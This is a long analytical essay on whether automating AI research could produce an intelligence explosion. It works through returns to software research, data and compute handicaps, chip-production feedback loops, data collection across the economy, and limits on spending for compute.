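The Jones equation shows when this conclusion holds. For fully automated research on fixed chips, ignoring any shortage of experiments, the growth rate of A is proportional to θ × A^(λ−β). A handicap that makes every step take 50% longer divides θ by 1.5 but does not change λ or β. The return r therefore stays the same, and progress still accelerates if it would have accelerated without the handicap.

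But if better data becomes harder to make with each step above the ceiling, the handicap grows with A, and β rises. The table compares the two cases with λ at 1. All the numbers are illustrative:

| Data handicap | β | r | First doubling of A | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 1.43 | 1 month | 0.15 months | 4.7 months |
| Constant, 50% | 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.5 months | 0.23 months | 7.0 months |
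| Grows by 32% per doubling | 1.1 | 0.91 | 1 month | 1.87 months | 13.9 months |

The constant handicap does more harm at first, but the growing one turns acceleration into a slowdown. With β at 0.7, this happens when the handicap grows by more than 23% each time software efficiency doubles. If r is already close to 1, much slower growth in the handicap would be enough.

The second step in Davidson's example is four times as fast as the first, which leaves a lot of room for error. The handicap would have to quadruple between the steps to cancel the acceleration. A one-time slowdown also lasts longer when r is smaller. If passing the ceiling suddenly cuts the growth rate by a third, progress regains its former pace after about two doublings when r is 1.43, but only after 12 when r is 1.05.

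A handicap can also add a fixed number of months to each step instead of a fixed percentage. If gathering or testing new data adds two months to every step, Davidson's four-month step takes six months, his one-month step takes three, and a third step that would have taken a week takes a little over two months. Progress speeds up at first but can never exceed one step every two months.

The compute used to generate data fits the same framework. Transformer reports guesses that companies use around 20% of their compute to generate data. If that share stays constant, the handicap to research does too. If each generation of models needs a larger share, less compute remains for experiments and for running AI researchers, and the effect resembles a rise in β.

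### Which case is more likely

Davidson expects a constant handicap because AI systems above the ceiling have already lost the help of human data. They lack it equally at every later step, so its absence does not make each step harder than the one before. Improvements may still become harder to find for other reasons, but in Davidson's view β already includes those.

The weakness in this argument is that researchers estimated β while companies were collecting data from people. Creating data from scratch is a different activity, and its difficulty may rise faster or more slowly. In a footnote, Davidson considers whether data has been getting steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. The measured β would then include an obstacle that stops growing once AI systems are past it. If that obstacle accounted for 0.2 of a β of 0.7 (invented numbers), β would fall to 0.5 and r would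 rise from 1.43 to 2. Davidson thinks a single jump in difficulty at the ceiling is more likely.

Sceptics have several reasons to expect each useful piece of feedback to need more compute and time as AI systems take on longer and more open-ended work. One is that harder tasks are often harder to check. Lean can reliably check a proof however clever it is, but testing a judgement about which research direction is most promising may take months of experiments. The falling accuracy of majority answers in *AERO* shows this difficulty on a small scale. However, better AI systems are also better judges. Bailey and colleagues note that AI systems for checking proofs written in ordinary language have improved rapidly.

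A reader of Davidson's essay argued that acceleration may be difficult or impossible until AI systems can learn from about as few examples as people do. Human researchers develop good judgement from a small number of experiments. Because the field keeps changing, AI systems that need huge numbers of examples might always be learning to judge outdated techniques, and the problem would get worse if techniques changed faster as progress sped up. Davidson replied that AI systems could match human researchers through their numbers, speed and knowledge before they learn as efficiently, and could use that advantage to improve how they learn.

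Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, told Transformer that much of the knowledge needed for AI research is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Collecting it could add several years, because the first attempts would fail and developers would have to learn how to use new kinds of data. That is a much longer delay than Davidson expects, but it would not necessarily raise β. For example, a long delay before AI systems can do all of the research is little help in predicting what happens afterwards.

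Existing experiments do not settle which case is right. In *Absolute Zero*, larger models gained more from self-play, which is encouraging for tasks that a computer can check. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tended to gain less from synthetic text in pretraining. The most useful test would repeat the same self-training with successive generations of models and measure how much compute each needs for an equal improvement. It would have to include tasks without automatic checks, where the two sides disagree most.

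## What continued growth in compute and data changes

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold each year, doubling every seven months. Eth and Davidson leave this growth out of their model but expect it to make a software intelligence explosion more likely. Whether they are right depends on the definition of an explosion, which could mean fast progress or accelerating progress.

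### Speed and acceleration

There is a mathematical objection to their view. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of hardware and software efficiency, and in an explosion that sum has to keep rising. Hardware that grows at a constant rate adds the same amount to the sum every year, so any rise has to come from software. If hardware grows steadily, an explosion therefore happens only if software efficiency grows faster than exponentially, and in that case it would happen without extra chips.

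Hardware also affects software, because researchers with more chips can run more and larger experiments and so find better algorithms. The growth rate of software therefore depends on the amount of compute, and the hardware and software terms in the sum are not independent.

The Jones equation can settle this. Suppose AI systems do all the research and a company's compute grows at a constant rate g, with constant shares for experiments and for running AI researchers. Experiment compute grows at g. Cognitive labour grows at g plus the growth rate of A, because more chips and better software both let the company run more AI researchers. In the Cobb-Douglas form:

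growth of E = γ × g + (1 − γ) × (g + growth of A) = g + (1 − γ) × growth of A

When software efficiency grows at a constant rate, that rate equals r times the growth rate of effort. Solving for it gives:

growth of A = r × g / [1 − r × (1 − γ)]

The fixed-compute return is r × (1 − γ). If it is below 1, software growth settles at a constant rate, regardless of its starting rate. For OpenAI's numbers (r = 0.96, γ = 0.67 and g = 1.3), that rate is about 1.8, or sixfold a year. If the fixed-compute return is above 1, progress accelerates even when g is zero.

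The table shows the yearly growth in software efficiency for several values of r, with γ at 0.67:

| r | Fixed-compute return | Compute grows 3.7-fold a year | Compute grows 1.9-fold a year | Compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 2.2-fold | 1.5-fold | growth fades |
| 0.96 | 0.32 | 6.2-fold | 2.5-fold | growth fades |
| 2 | 0.66 | 2,100-fold | 46-fold | growth fades |
| 3.5 | 1.16 | accelerates | accelerates | accelerates |

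The objection is therefore correct about the threshold, which is the same in every column. But below the threshold, progress fades if compute stays fixed, whereas it continues at a steady and possibly very high rate if compute keeps growing.

Growth in compute matters a great deal for forecasts about speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study that asked for the probability that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In the OpenAI example, effective compute had been growing at 1.1 + 1.3, or 2.4 a year. An r of about 1.8 would eventually triple that rate, but unlimited acceleration would need an r above 3.

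Progress can also surge before it settles. Suppose automation suddenly raises research effort tenfold and λ is 0.5. Software efficiency had been growing threefold a year, and now grows at these yearly rates:

| Time since automation | Compute grows 3.7-fold a year | Compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 year | 11-fold | 4.7-fold |
| 5 years | 6.4-fold | 1.6-fold |

Progress slows in both cases after the initial jump. With growing compute, however, it remains faster than it was before automation.

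If labour and experiment compute are complements, growing compute raises the limit on research effort. AI researchers eventually become so plentiful that effort grows only as fast as experiment compute, and software growth settles at r × g, where g is the growth rate of experiment compute. Software then improves 3.5-fold a year if r is 0.96 and about 13-fold if r is 2. No value of r produces an explosion unless better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

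More chips may not allow more useful experiments. If experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training run, and that run grows as fast as the company's total compute, the number of experiments the company can run stays constant. In the Cobb-Douglas case with OpenAI's numbers, software growth then settles at 1.8-fold a year instead of sixfold.

The derivation also assumes that a company can get more research done by running more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to make NanoGPT train faster. The agents found some improvements at low cost, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars, while the returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run. If they are typical, running today's agents on more chips adds little research, and growth in cognitive labour depends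 more on improving the agents.

### When returns depend on training scale

So far, r has been a constant, but it could change as training runs grow. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of scale-dependent algorithms, in which T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms increase capability only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until the developer obtains more compute. If training compute grows 3.3-fold a year, capability can therefore grow at most 11-fold a year in the long run, even with unlimited AI researchers.

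Scale could also raise r if larger training runs make new kinds of algorithms possible. As an invented example, suppose r starts at 2.8 and rises by 0.1 whenever compute grows tenfold. With compute growing 3.7-fold a year, r would pass the threshold of about 3 within four years. The objection about exponentials would then fail, because steady growth in compute would eventually cause an explosion that could not have happened at the start.

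Past discoveries may be a poor guide to what researchers would find with fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because their runs kept growing. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

### Three feedback loops

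In all these cases, compute grows at a rate that AI progress does not affect. But AI systems could also help design and build chips and earn the money to buy them. Compute could then grow faster than exponentially, and the objection would no longer apply.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, data and other software. In the chip technology loop, they take over research at companies such as Nvidia (AI chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (equipment for chip factories). In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots do all the physical work of making chips, from mining the materials to building and running the factories.

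The table gives their estimates for each loop. Each probability is the chance that progress accelerates once AI systems do all the relevant work, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Loop | Main delays | Probability for this loop alone | Probability with the loops above it | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | 10^12-fold |
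| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, and many more to make a new stock of chips | 65% | 75% | A further 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% | A further 10^5-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. The software figure partly reflects an estimated return of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The chip production estimate has a simpler basis. If robots can do all the work of making robots and factories, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build more. That is enough for exponential growth, and any improvement in the robots' design accelerates it, unless raw materials become much harder to obtain.

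They expect AI systems to take over the loops in the order the table lists them. Chip research is harder to automate than software research because much of the knowledge passes directly from experienced researchers to their apprentices, outside the AI companies, and because many of the experiments have to be done physically.

### Why several loops need weaker returns

*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) combines software and hardware in one model. In the model, the amount of AI labour is software efficiency times the number of chips times the quality of each chip. This labour replaces people in software research, chip research, other research and the production of goods.

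The model adds up how much a 1% rise in AI labour increases AI labour in the next round. Growth becomes explosive if the total is more than 1%. With rounded estimates, the condition is:

r × f(software) + 5 × f(chips) + 0.5 × f(other research) + f(production) > 1

Each f is the fraction of that activity's tasks that AI systems do. The 5 is the return to chip research, based on Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more powerful chips. The 0.5 comes from the return of 0.32 for the whole economy, adjusted because economic growth also pays for more machines and chips.

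If AI systems do all software research and nothing else, the condition is r > 1, as in the simple software-only model. If they also do 5% of chip research, r only has to exceed 0.75. The loops support each other because better chips can run more AI researchers, who improve both software and chips.

This version leaves out experiment compute. Adding it with weight γ changes the software term from r to r / (1 + γr), if experiments benefit from better and more plentiful chips but not from more efficient software. With γ at 0.67 and all software research automated, the required r is:

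| Share of chip research that AI systems do | r needed for an explosion |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| 5% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.75 |
| 20% | any positive value |

An r of 0.96 is too low for a software-only explosion, but it would be enough for an explosion if AI systems also did a little over 8% of chip research.

These results depend heavily on the return of 5 for chips. That estimate has the same weakness as the ones for software, because it comes from decades in which all the inputs to hardware research grew. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect a lower return to cognitive labour alone, and a further fall as chips approach physical limits. If the true value is 2.5, the shares in the table's left-hand column double. The model also uses Cobb-Douglas functions, which rule out hard bottlenecks, and leaves out the time it takes to build factories.

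Davidson and colleagues' *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* simulates fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. In the rounded condition from the 2025 presentation, automating 5% of the other activities contributes about 0.33, so r needs to be at least 0.68. But if software research needs experiment compute, then with OpenAI's numbers the software term is 0.58 and the total is 0.91, just below the threshold. Modest automation outside software may therefore be enough for explosive growth, but only if experiments are not too important to software research.

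### The time it takes to build chips

Meeting the condition does not make growth fast. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, emphasises the generation time, the time it takes to go round a feedback loop once. The usual equations assume that improvements feed back continuously. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, growth cannot become infinite at a finite date, however large the improvement in each generation.

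Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each generation of chip factories takes two years, and the first three generations multiply compute by 10, 20 and 40 (invented values). Compute grows 8,000-fold in six years, and its growth rate rises with each generation. But the hardware loop runs only three times in that period, while a software loop that takes three months would run 24 times.

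Ord also shows that growth can accelerate without reaching infinity in finite time, even if feedback is continuous. If the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of capability, capability rises as a double exponential, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. The Jones equation excludes this case because it only allows powers of A. Assuming an r above 1 in that equation is therefore a stronger assumption than assuming that growth accelerates.

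Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe a gradual scenario in which progress accelerates only when improvements in chip production add to those in software and chip technology. Progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and eventually speeds up until effective compute doubles within months. In a bumpier scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid explosion, then progress slows until the hardware loops take over. If the software explosion is a millionfold or more, it might produce technology that greatly shortens the delays in making chips, so the next stage also starts quickly.

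### Data from use across the economy

As more people use AI, developers can also collect more data. In a data centre, AI systems can write a program, run it and learn from the result. They have far fewer chances to learn how workers operate the machines in a factory, or how an analyst built a financial model if they can see only the finished spreadsheet. Chan and colleagues add that fields such as biology may depend on real-world feedback, which can be slow, expensive and unreliable.

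Growth in data speeds up progress in the same way as growth in compute. If data has a 20% weight in the OpenAI example and the other inputs share the remaining 80%, software growth settles at about 5.3-fold a year when data grows 3.5-fold, compared with 3.8-fold when data is fixed. The feedback itself becomes stronger only if better AI systems attract more use and that use produces data that helps improve them.

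In an essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that developers could collect data from the whole economy quickly. If 1,000 people in every job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI systems would have about 300 years of experience in each job after four months. Roles that only one person in a company can do would take longer, because an AI system would have to learn by watching that person.

Whether 300 years is enough depends on sample efficiency. Suppose a person needs ten years to master a job and an AI system needs 100,000 times as much experience. The system would need a million years of experience, which 1,000 workers would take 1,000 years to provide. Davidson avoids this problem by assuming that a software intelligence explosion happens first and produces algorithms that learn at least as efficiently as people.

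Such algorithms would have to work outside the data centre where AI systems developed them. Davidson expects them to, because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained models. The AlphaZero algorithm, for example, learned both chess and Go, although a model trained to play chess cannot play Go. Developers could also test new algorithms on many different digital tasks and a few physical ones. A sceptic might still doubt that the explosion will come first. If it does not, AI systems may have to learn many jobs with much less efficient algorithms, and the supply of data could determine how fast automation spreads.

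Companies may also refuse to share their data. Their knowledge of their work may be their main advantage over competitors, who could soon be using an AI system trained on it. Many businesses buy AI services only if the developer promises not to train on their data.

An AI developer could offer a company more for its data than the data is worth to it, but such deals might still fail. In Davidson's example, three companies in the sandwich industry each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, and the third company can take $4 because the others need what it has. The two sellers then share $1, less than the $2 they earned together before. A deal with all three could leave everyone better off, but at least one company would get no more than $3 and could get $4 by holding out, so no deal is stable.

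Davidson thinks that exclusive agreements would solve much of this problem. A developer could train a system on one company's data and let only that company use it. Competitors would then have to adopt AI or fall behind. Davidson guesses that AI systems could learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion, though distrust, employee resistance and legal restrictions could delay this. Exclusive agreements would also weaken the feedback loop, since developers could not combine data from many companies to train a better general system.

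### The case for broad automation

The condition from the software-hardware model also shows why many economists focus more on automating the whole economy. If AI systems and robots produce all goods, the production term alone equals 1, which puts the economy at the threshold even without further discoveries. Any contribution from research then pushes it over, so an explosion no longer requires a high return to software research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, likewise conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would have a dramatic effect on its own.

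Epoch AI reaches a similar view from its estimates of r. It considers accelerating growth likely if AI systems automate research while the compute that runs them also grows. The conditions for growth to accelerate through software alone are much stricter, especially if software progress depends on hardware progress.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another feedback loop, which does not require better algorithms. More capable AI systems raise output, the extra output pays for more training compute and data, and these make the next systems more capable. The strength of this loop is the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in capabilities, multiplied by the percentage rise in capabilities from 1% more compute and data. If the product is above 1, the loop accelerates on its own. If the product is lower, the loop still adds to the feedback from software research.

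The wider economy shows little sign of such a loop yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The survey is weak evidence about a future in which AI systems can do whole jobs, but it suggests that capabilities can rise a long way before output responds much.

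The loop could also remain weak if AI systems become much better at optimising algorithms but not at most other work. Software efficiency could then improve faster without an equally large rise in the economic output that would pay for more chips.

### Paying for more compute

The same loop operates within AI companies on a smaller scale. Better models bring in more revenue, which helps pay for the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but investors still finance most of the companies' spending. Compute can therefore grow faster than revenue while investors are optimistic, and its growth can slow if they lose confidence, even if the technology is still improving.

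According to Chan and colleagues, frontier AI companies are already spending more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Local opposition also limits growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion.

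Even without opposition, spending cannot grow much faster than the economy indefinitely. Suppose spending on AI chips starts at 1% of an economy's output and each dollar buys 35% more computation every year. For compute to grow 3.3-fold a year, spending would have to grow 2.4-fold a year, and it would exceed the economy's entire output in a little over five years. Cunningham and colleagues call this problem "running out of GDP".

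Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, say 3% a year, compute would grow by about 40% a year. With an r of 0.96 and a compute share of 0.67, software growth would fall from 5.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year. AI could prevent this slowdown only by making the economy grow much faster before spending reached that limit.
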